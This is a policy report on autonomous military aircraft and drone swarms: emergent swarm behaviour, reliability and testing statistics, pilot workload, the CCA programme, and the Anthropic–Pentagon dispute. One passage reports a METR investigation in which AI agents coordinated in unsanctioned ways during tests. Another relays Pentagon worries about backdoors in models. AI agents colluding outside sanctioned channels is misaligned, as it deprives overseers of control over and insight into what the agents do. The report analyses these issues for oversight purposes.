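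Researchers building tools to calibrate trust have also encountered the problem of averages. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested a chatbot that compares a user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. The estimate started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand, which they listed among the design's faults. Their test had only fifteen sessions and no military task, but an aircraft that displayed one overall reliability figure would have the same defect.

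Testing a system in every combination of task and conditions takes many trials. Ten tasks, in three kinds of weather, by day and night, with and without jamming, make 120 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 faultless trials for each combination, or 36,000 in total. Only simulators can run that many, but they miss some faults. A practical compromise is to simulate every combination and then test a sample of them in live flights. If the system does worse in flight than in simulation, engineers should lower their confidence in both that combination and similar ones.

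Finally, the operator has to know which square of the map matches the mission. The operator can see the weather and the shape of the area but not an enemy's new missile, and the map has no column for one.

### Which limits come to light, and when

Some limits can be known before a mission because they follow from the system's design or test record. A laser range-finder cannot measure the depth of water, and a car with no sensor underneath cannot detect a person there. Engineers can list these blind spots, and planners can check which conditions have not been tested. They can then keep the machine out of those conditions without relying on its judgement.

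Other limits appear only during the mission. Fog, darkness and a failed sensor all alter the data in ways a novelty detector can measure. Disagreement between sensors is another warning sign. In the Cruise crash, the accelerometers registered an impact while the cameras showed nobody in the way. Software that stayed still in response to this conflict would have spared the pedestrian the worst of the harm. When such a warning comes in time, the system can hand over control to a person or to the simple verified controller used in runtime assurance.

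Some limits are discovered only after something goes wrong. The longer missile range does not change the sensor picture until the enemy fires, and designers discovered phantom braking from crashes. Better confidence scores would not have helped with either. Commanders can control how much they lose before they learn of such a limit. If an air force normally loses 5 percent of its uncrewed aircraft per sortie, two losses in a row would happen by chance once in 400 pairs of flights. A written rule to stop after two such losses would have ended Scenario Zero early, even though the agent could not identify the cause. The rule would have come too late if the commander had sent ten aircraft at once.

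Cummings credits the exchange of accident reports with solving many of the problems that automation brought to airliners in the 1990s, and criticises self-driving car companies for not sharing theirs. But people can only report failures they notice. An air force notices when its own aircraft do not return. If a drone mistakes warm radiators for soldiers and attacks the building, however, its log may record a successful strike, and no one will discover the error unless they investigate.

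## Behaviour that emerges when many systems interact

An operator could know every limit of one aircraft and still not know what twenty of them will do together. Each aircraft reacts to its neighbours, which react in turn, so the group may do something that nobody programmed into any of them. Armed forces want some of this unprogrammed behaviour. According to *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, they hope that drone swarms, like natural swarms, will organise themselves, adapt quickly and do things that a single member could not.

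### How three rules move a group

Take three small drones, A, B and C, flying side by side towards a target, 100 metres apart. Many times a second, each one calculates

new velocity = old velocity + push away from anything too close + fraction of (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + pull towards the target.

The three added terms make a drone keep its distance, match speed and seek the target, but none of them describes what the group should do.

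Drone A, on the left, detects a radio mast ahead and moves 80 metres to the right. It is now 20 metres from B, so B moves about 80 metres too, and then so does C. Speed matching keeps the three together as they avoid the mast, which only A detected, and their attraction to the target then brings them back towards their old course.

Suppose instead that C starts 50 metres from closed airspace. The same movement puts it 30 metres inside. Nothing has malfunctioned, but C never detected the mast, so an operator watching C sees it cross the boundary for no visible reason. Testing C alone would not have revealed the problem. A runtime-assurance monitor could hold C at the boundary, but the three drones would then have to fit into 170 metres instead of 200, and engineers would have to decide beforehand how far to relax the spacing rule.

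Real swarms have had similar trouble. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of air and ground robots in mock towns on army bases. One team planned for 250 vehicles and ended up with 183, of which 139 were drones. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe how these drones got in each other's way:

1. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another.
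2. Hovering used up its battery, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in flight.
3. A drone with a low battery flew back to the launch zone automatically.
4. Returning drones crowded the air above the launch zone, where they could block others.

Each of these rules is sensible for a single drone. Together they can form a loop in which congestion causes more congestion.

Brown and Adams also cite a 2002 study by Lerman and Galstyan, in which adding robots raised a swarm's total performance at first, although each robot did less. Beyond a certain size, extra robots reduced the total. For example, suppose each robot in the group lowers every robot's output by half a percent of its unhindered level. Fifty robots then do the work of 37.5 unhindered ones and 100 do the work of 50, but 150 do only as much as 50 robots did.

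### Trusilo's two levels

The OFFSET drones searched for routes partly at random, so nobody could predict exactly which way a particular drone would fly. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, thinks this uncertainty may be acceptable. In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, he argues that individual drones can become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable.

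Suppose that ten drones have to destroy six radars. Each has an 80 percent chance of getting through the defences, independently of the others, and each one that gets through destroys one radar. Planners could assign the drones in advance, two each to four of the radars and one each to the other two. The chance of destroying all six would then be

0.96⁴ × 0.8² = 54 percent,

because a pair of drones fails only if neither gets through. If the survivors instead divide the radars among themselves on arrival, any six are enough. The chance that at least six of the ten get through is

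Σ C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from ten. This comes to about 97 percent. The price of the improvement is that no one knows before the attack which drone will go to which radar.

Trusilo adds that unpredictable drones are harder to defend against. He concludes that ethical principles for military AI cannot simply demand predictability and reliability, because the same system can pass or fail depending on whether one assesses the individual drone or the swarm. Critics who object to unpredictable drones and supporters who point to a dependable swarm can therefore both be right. Such a swarm could also meet the ICRC's standard, which concerns effects, if its commander knows that it will attack only those six radars.

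But Trusilo shows only that this combination is possible. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone made by the Emirati company Halcon, and he relies on the capabilities the company advertises instead of test results. The advantage also depends on each drone being fairly likely to get through. If each has only a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least six do is 38 percent, which is lower than a single drone's chance.

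### What a shared fault does

The 97 percent figure also depends on the drones failing independently. If their failures instead all came from a shared map that was wrong on one mission in five, all ten would succeed or fail together, and the swarm would be no more reliable than one drone. The table includes a milder case, in which a shared fault stops every drone on 5 percent of missions and the other failures are independent. A single drone succeeds 80 percent of the time in every row.

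| Failures | 10 drones, 6 needed | 100 drones, 60 needed |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 96.7% | 99.9999% |
| Shared fault on 5% of missions | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| All shared | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If drones fail independently, a large enough swarm almost never fails. If a shared fault disables the whole swarm 5 percent of the time, adding drones cannot raise the success rate above 95 percent. Testing drones one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because a single drone's record would be the same in each.

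In December 2020, a US Air Force F-16 dropped two bombs that could communicate with each other. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, compared it with rules loaded before the flight, and together selected two targets of higher priority. But both had the wrong software load, and the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) reports that both bombs hit a failsafe location that planners had chosen in advance. The failsafe protected against the error, but the second bomb did not, because it had the same fault. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports that engineers corrected the software, and that in the next test four bombs divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated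 times.

One way to keep the members of a swarm from sharing a weakness is to give them different software. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) recommends developing several models for the same task, because an enemy who obtains the single "best" one can find a weakness that works against every copy. But different models may also interact in unexpected ways. The company Emergence ran simulated worlds of AI agents and claims, according to the technology site Verdict, that agents which behaved predictably in isolation became less predictable among agents built on other models. The company was arguing against relying on such agents alone, and a simulated society is very different from a drone swarm, so this is only a reason to test mixed swarms as carefully as uniform ones.

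UNIDIR argues more broadly that backup parts can themselves cause accidents, because they add interactions that operators cannot see and encourage people to take more risks. A commander who believes that ten drones together are 97 percent reliable may send them on a mission he would never have given to a single drone.

### People as part of the group

Emergent behaviour can also arise between a person and a machine. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) point out that the person and the machine each have their own cycle of observing, deciding and acting, often at different speeds. They illustrate this with an invented AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the landing order of aircraft. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to arrange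 an earlier landing for an aircraft with a fuel emergency.

When two landing orders are almost equally good, a slight change in an aircraft's speed can change which one the software recommends. If the software updates every five seconds and the controller needs 20 seconds to read and check a recommendation, the recommendation may change four times before the controller can act on it. The controller might start to ignore the advice, or accept whatever is on the screen without understanding it. The team then performs badly, even though the software's answers are all correct and the controller is acting reasonably.

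Engineers can reduce this problem by having the software keep its current recommendation until another is clearly better. But Larwood and colleagues warn that if one unstable system feeds another, the second can amplify the instability. They recommend tracing each possible failure through the whole team at the design stage.

People can also command a swarm without following each member. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can. At the final OFFSET exercise, one commander at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. The commander could order a search of a building and let software choose the nearest suitable vehicles. Of 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload, taken every five seconds, 3.2 percent indicated overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

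This is a practical example of Trusilo's two levels, because the commanders controlled what the group did without deciding which drone did it. However, the study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system, and its workload estimates came from models trained on a different task. Weather also changed how the vehicles carried out their tasks from one shift to the next, and buildings sometimes cut them off from the network. The exercise shows that experts can complete missions this way, but not how quickly an ordinary soldier would notice a group going wrong.

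### Opponents that react to each other

An enemy's system can become part of the same loop. Suppose that two countries guard a border with automatic patrols. One country's software sends 1.2 drones for every drone it detects on the other side, and the other country's software sends 0.9. The second country's engineers might reasonably call their rule restrained, since it always sends fewer drones than it sees. But after each full exchange, the numbers grow by a factor of

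1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.

After 30 exchanges, the patrols are about ten times as large. If each exchange takes ten seconds, a patrol of 10 drones grows to about 100 in five minutes, before most commanders could find out what started the incident. With 0.8 in place of 0.9, each exchange would multiply the size of the patrols by 0.96, so they would shrink. Whether the incident grows depends on both sides' rules, but each side's engineers can test only their own.

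Unintended interactions of this kind between trading programs have caused sudden losses in financial markets. UNIDIR reports that some experts fear an equivalent among weapons, which Scharre calls a "flash war". The comparison is imperfect because a weapon has to travel to its target and an electronic order does not. But it also understates one danger, because no one can halt the forces of both sides in a crisis the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

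Companies are already building systems that react to one another. In September 2026, Lockheed Martin demonstrated defensive drones that form a three-dimensional barrier against an attacking swarm and change formation when the attackers change course. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports the company's claim that the barrier kept working after some drones temporarily lost their connection. This is useful because the remaining drones compensate for the missing ones. But an attacking swarm could learn to move in ways that draw the barrier to one side, and the barrier's designers would not know which movements had that effect until they faced such an attack.

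An enemy can also interfere with the messages inside a swarm. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that a group's safety depends on the integrity of the local information its members use to coordinate. In the mast example, a false message reporting a nonexistent drone 20 metres to the left of B would push B and C to the right, sending C into the closed airspace.

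### Why tests cannot settle the matter

A group of n drones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones form 45 pairs and 100 drones form 4,950. If the drones are identical, engineers do not need to test every pair, because a result for one pair applies to the rest. But identical drones can be in different conditions. If each may be working normally, low on battery, out of contact or damaged, 100 identical drones can be divided among these four conditions in 176,851 ways, without counting differences in position and speed.

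Small trials can miss problems that become common in large groups. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says it recently helped to develop a test swarm of eight drones, which the army has experimented with for eight weeks. Eight drones form 28 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of interacting dangerously on each mission (an invented figure), the swarm would have a dangerous interaction on 0.28 percent of missions, and there would be a 43 percent chance of seeing no such interaction in 300 missions. A swarm of 100 drones with the same software would have one on 39 percent of missions.

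Testing the full swarm avoids this mistake but leaves considerable risk. As with a single aircraft, after 300 missions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An army that flew ten such missions a day could therefore have a failure every ten days on average.

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project is meant to produce "validated swarm packages", including aircraft, software and tactics, that are ready to pass to combat units in 90 days or less (DefenseScoop, 2026). Completing 300 full missions in 90 days would take more than three a day, with no time to correct a fault and start again.

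Simulation can supply many more missions than field tests. Brown and Adams used it to study congestion before and after the final OFFSET exercise. It is well suited to finding traffic jams because the rules that cause them are in the software, but it is less useful for finding problems whose causes designers left out of the simulation. A mathematical proof would be stronger than either simulation or field tests, and engineers can sometimes prove that simple spacing rules prevent collisions under stated assumptions. However, UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could produce formal proofs of behaviour for learned systems. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof, but the limits it enforces cover only the interactions that engineers thought to include.

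### What the trials have disclosed

Military announcements of swarm trials mostly describe what worked. In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers tested swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. A drone operator told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that they were using "a pretty simple AI software" to divide a sector among the drones. At Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded three types of armed drone in nearly simultaneous strikes. A defence official told DefenseScoop that this was the first armed swarm demonstration on American soil. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a later live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and missiles.

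These trials show that small groups can carry out coordinated tasks, but they provide little evidence about emergent behaviour. Drones that strike at the same time may be following separate instructions without reacting to each other. A DARPA slide on why swarms are difficult similarly places scripted, rule-based behaviour at the simple end of a scale and adaptive collaboration at the complex end. Good performance on scripted tasks is weak evidence of how drones will perform when they have to adapt to each other.

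The OFFSET researchers disclosed much more, including blocked drones, lost communications and differences between shifts. Their vehicles were cheap and mostly off the shelf, and their targets were printed tags, so they risked little by being open. The Air Force was also open about its two bombs, but their problem was an ordinary fault, the wrong software load. The bombs could use only an approved list of "plays", group behaviours that they switched on or off under conditions set in advance. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls this list a playbook. It limits surprises, although the bombs could still switch on an approved play when their planners did not expect it.

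Armed forces have good reasons to keep their swarms' weaknesses secret, so the public cannot tell whether harmful emergent behaviour is rare in military swarms or rarely reported. The register of failures and near misses in the US Senate's draft law could help answer this if it also records incidents in which every drone worked as designed.

### What carries over to weapons

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI developers' agents coordinated in unsanctioned ways during tests in July 2026.

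That finding does not apply directly to most drone swarms. Drones A, B and C exchange positions and speeds in a fixed format, so they cannot propose a new plan to each other or open a new channel. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also distinguishes older, rule-based autonomous systems from current AI agents. Klare, in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, warns that emergent behaviour could lead armed drones into a kind of groupthink. The warning is speculative for weapons with a short list of approved plays, but more relevant to command software such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, in which agents may be able to write their own messages and plans.

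The need to test the group as well as its members does carry over, as does the need to record what they send each other. DARPA's DICE programme, whose name includes the phrase "controlled emergence", also aims for better control. It seeks theory and algorithms for groups of different AI agents that coordinate without a central controller. DARPA is still soliciting proposals, which suggests that engineers do not yet have a general method.

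With weapons, a swarm's success rate also leaves out part of the harm. Suppose that each of ten drones has an independent 2 percent chance of striking something it should not. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18 percent.

A swarm can be much more likely than a single drone to destroy its targets and also much more likely to hit a civilian. A commander needs both figures, because the law protects people from each strike and does not excuse a wrong one when the others succeed. Coordination can increase the risk to civilians if one drone mistakes a bus for a missile launcher and passes the label to the others, but it can reduce that risk if a second drone has to confirm the target with a different sensor before any drone attacks.

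## What this means for adopting autonomous aircraft and weapons

The U.S. Air Force plans to buy hundreds of autonomous jets, but no published study has tested whether its pilots would let a jet continue an unexpected but helpful action. Pilots and commanders will have to decide how much to rely on these aircraft while much of the evidence is still missing.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme in late 2026

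In June 2026, the Air Force ordered two uncrewed fighters into production, one from General Atomics and one from Anduril. The two jets had first flown only in August and October 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. When it placed the order, the Air Force planned to have more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of 500 by 2032 and announced the aircraft's official names, the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that General Atomics has brought in a Boeing subsidiary to meet the demand.

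The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy the first aircraft, $150 million towards the following year's purchases and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Congress still had to approve these sums, and a stopgap law held spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*. The Air Force once aimed to pay $20 million per jet, according to Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV*, a Vietnamese news report. At that price, 500 jets would cost $10 billion.

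The Air Force buys its aircraft separately from the software agents that fly their missions. It chose six companies for a six-year pool of software contracts, so it can order aircraft now without committing to one agent. But a squadron might keep the same jets and receive an agent that behaves differently. Its pilots' experience with the old agent would then be a poor guide to the new one.

### What the aircraft may decide alone

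In the test flights that Search describes, the agent held a height and speed and chose which way to turn. People still make the decisions about using weapons. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference in December 2026 that the aircraft's data must reach "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions".

This division of work is the Air Force's choice, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. It is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a pilot can approve strikes only on targets that somebody or something has found. If four uncrewed aircraft select their own routes and search areas, they influence which targets the pilot considers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado likewise approved a target that software had labelled.

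### How much a pilot can supervise

Cropsey said mental load was already "literally overwhelming" operators, and connecting more aircraft could drown them in data. He wants the controls to be like a phone, complex inside but simple to use. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that F-22 pilots will be the first to control the drones from the air. Nobody has announced how many each pilot will manage, but past proposals range from three to eight.

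Suppose each aircraft does something unexpected every ten minutes, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to check it and respond. Three aircraft would take up 15 percent of the pilot's time, and eight would take up 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a ratio of aircraft to pilots that works on a quiet patrol may fail when conditions change and surprises become more frequent.

A simple display helps with routine commands, but it can hide the details a pilot needs to judge unexpected behaviour. Unlike most phone users, the pilot may have to decide within a minute whether that behaviour is a fault. The best compromise may be to show one useful check, such as whether the projected track stays out of closed airspace.

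In 2022, the former F-16 pilot Heather Penney wrote that the effectiveness of drone wingmen would depend mainly on how well they teamed with people, and less on their weapons and sensors. Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, reports that she wanted operators involved early in development and warned against overloading them. Four years later, the jets are in production and Cropsey still describes the workload as an unsolved problem.

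### Manuals and training

The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use the jets before ordinary squadrons receive them. The Air Force is also testing how to deploy, operate and support them in prototype trials at Creech and Edwards air force bases. The draft operating manuals give no guidance on how to judge unexpected behavior, a gap Search criticized.

Tucker (September 2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Permissions deserve as much attention as training, because a pilot who correctly judges that an odd turn is sound may still stop it if the rules do not clearly allow the aircraft to leave its planned route.

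*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust. Cropsey likewise wants crews to make their mistakes in a virtual world first. On an Air & Space Forces Association panel, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, he described his five-year aim as "creating high trust human machine teams". High trust is a sensible aim only if the agents are trustworthy. In a simulator, instructors can insert both helpful surprises and faults, and teach pilots when to distrust an agent.

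The research organisation RAND recommends that the Air Force treat knowledge of AI as part of combat readiness. Officers would earn a series of short certificates, according to Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). RAND found few assessments of such certificates in the armed forces and wants trials first. That caution is wise, because Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, so a short course could increase overreliance. It would also teach a pilot little about how a particular agent behaves.

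### Paying for autonomy and getting remote control

Adoption could fail if pilots interrupt every unexpected action. The agent would still save them from flying each jet by joystick, but they would have to watch it constantly and redirect it each time. With the invented numbers above, a pilot who can spend one minute in ten handling surprises could manage two aircraft. If the Air Force had bought eight for each fighter, the other six, worth $120 million at the old target price, would have to stay on the ground or fly fixed patterns.

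Overriding an unproven system whenever it does something unexpected can be the right policy while faults are common and harmful. But the policy can remain in place after it is no longer justified, because each override prevents operators from seeing how the unexpected action would have turned out, and that evidence might have changed the policy.

Engineers could recover some of this evidence by recording the situation at every override and letting the agent continue from there in a simulator. After several hundred replays, the Air Force could estimate how many of the stopped actions were sound. The estimate would be too high if the simulator left out the conditions that make the agent fail, so investigators would need to check a sample in live flight.

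Cropsey earlier suggested keeping AI to narrow tasks at first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators would then have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and could check the machine's work. This is a reasonable way to catch faults but a bad way to find helpful surprises, because those results contradict what the operator expects.

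### Relying on the aircraft too early

Operators may also face pressure to rely on a system before anyone knows how well it works. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), an article for an Air Force base, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's call for "an AI-first warfighting force across all domains". Stassis (2026) reports in *‘Let the AI do it’* that Kendall used the title phrase when comparing machines with human operators.

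Some of the pressure to adopt autonomous weapons comes from the speed of drone attacks. At a conference in September, Michael Hiatt of the weapons company Epirus discussed defending bases against drones, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. He expects people to approve each step at first, and eventually to start the process and then stay out of it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt's company has a commercial interest in this future, but he is right that a person cannot carefully approve each shot when many drones arrive at once.

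To be 95 percent confident that a dangerous fault occurs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights, testers need about 30,000 flights without that fault. A test unit flying four times a day would need more than 20 years to complete them, while a fleet of 500 jets, each flying once a day, would need two months. Most of the evidence about rare faults will therefore come after squadrons have begun to use the aircraft.

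An air force cannot avoid this by testing for longer, but it can limit the harm from early faults. It could first let the agent improvise on patrols far from crewed aircraft, and beside a crewed fighter only after thousands of flights. A fixed delivery date makes such a plan harder to follow. If 500 jets arrive by 2032 and the agent is cleared only for distant patrols, commanders will want to use the expensive aircraft for more than that.

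### Other services and wartime choices

The US Navy and Marine Corps have their own programmes for uncrewed wingmen and face the same questions about workload. They and the Air Force are developing common controls so that, for example, a Navy pilot could take over an Air Force drone during a mission if its first controller had to leave or was shot down. The new controller may never have flown with the drone's agent, whereas Wood proposes a handler who knows one system well. Shared control therefore strengthens the case for a manual that covers agents on every aircraft, as Search proposes.

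After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews switched to manual engagement. This did little to weaken their defense because Iraq was firing few missiles. But if 12 missiles arrived within two minutes and a crew needed 30 seconds to judge each one, it could judge only four, and the other eight would get through unless the system fired by itself. The prudent level of autonomy therefore depends partly on how fast the enemy is firing, and a crew may have to change modes during a single attack.

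In the 2026 conflict with Iran, the US military used AI differently. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions. This keeps a person between the software and the weapon, although the Tornado case shows that person is not always an effective safeguard.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

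The military used Claude, among other AI models, during the Iran campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Claude is a large language model, which is software trained mainly on text, and it can also carry out tasks with other programs. By then, its maker, Anthropic, was in open conflict with the Pentagon over what the military could use it for.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth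 directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic based its case on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and could not be relied on for the judgement that trained troops exercise. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

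The Pentagon's published concerns were more about whether it could rely on the supplier. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, but maintained that it could not trust the company.

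Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the most persuasive version of the government's case. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier that can withhold an important technology or place conditions on it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Although Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, the Pentagon would still depend on the company for the next one.

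Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The two limits existed only in the contract, since the company had no technical way to enforce them.

The courts have reached different results under two laws. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, holding that it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November.

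These rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier and do not establish how well Claude would select targets. Amodei's statement gives no error rate for such a weapon, and the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose did not depend on showing that Claude was ready for use in one. A judgement about a language model also does not apply to the agents that fly uncrewed jets, which do a narrower task and have different weaknesses.

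The dispute still matters for those jets because Hegseth issued a rule in January requiring Pentagon contracts for AI services to allow any lawful use. Under such a clause, a company that thinks its agent is unsafe in fog could warn the Air Force but could not use the contract to forbid flights in fog. The Air Force's own testers and commanders would have to set that limit.

### Who answers for an unscripted act

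Suppose that an uncrewed jet turns unexpectedly and hits another aircraft. The people involved controlled different things. The supplier built the agent, testers approved it for certain conditions, a commander assigned the mission and a pilot supervised it. A practical way to divide responsibility is to ask who could best have prevented the particular cause:

| Cause | Who could best have prevented it | What investigators should check |
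|---|---|---|
| Software fault in approved conditions | Supplier and testers | Software version and test results |
| Goal that omitted something important | Supplier and the officials who set the requirements | The reward and the written requirements |
| Mission outside the tested conditions | Commander | Mission plan and operating envelope |
| Interaction between aircraft | Testers who approved the group | Messages between the aircraft |
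| Visible fault with enough time to stop it | Operator | Cockpit display and time available |

An officer can be the person best placed to prevent an accident without being legally guilty, because the officer may not have known enough to commit a crime, as in Scherer's case of the mistaken sniper nest. Several people can also each contribute a little to an accident. If a supplier gave a vague warning about fog, testers flew only a few missions in fog, and a commander sent the jet into it anyway, each could blame the others.

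A supplier may have little control over its product after delivery, as the Anthropic case shows. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises those tests. It is fair to hold a supplier in this position responsible for defects it should have found and limits it failed to disclose. But the supplier has a good defence if the military used the product in conditions the supplier had warned against. The Pentagon's claim to full authority over lawful uses strengthens this defence, because whoever decides how to use a system should answer for that decision.

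Senior officials have so far had to answer mainly to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports can show who approved a weapon, but Congress would also need test results to judge whether the approval came too early.

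How armed forces assign blame will also affect how pilots use the machines. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, their rules will mostly ensure someone can be blamed, and the Pentagon will adopt little AI. The article gives too little weight to the people a wrong attack would harm, but it identifies a real incentive. A pilot who lets a bad turn continue may face an inquiry, while one who stops a good turn almost never will, so the safest choice for the pilot's career is to stop everything. Officials who have promised 500 aircraft by a certain date have the opposite incentive, because a delay is visible at once and a rare fault may not appear for years.

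Squadrons could reduce the first bias by reviewing a sample of overrides as carefully as they review accidents, and by not punishing a pilot whose decision was reasonable given the information in the cockpit. The officials who approve an agent could reduce the second by signing a statement of the conditions it has been tested in and how often it failed. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the pilot had misjudged the aircraft or had received it before it was ready.
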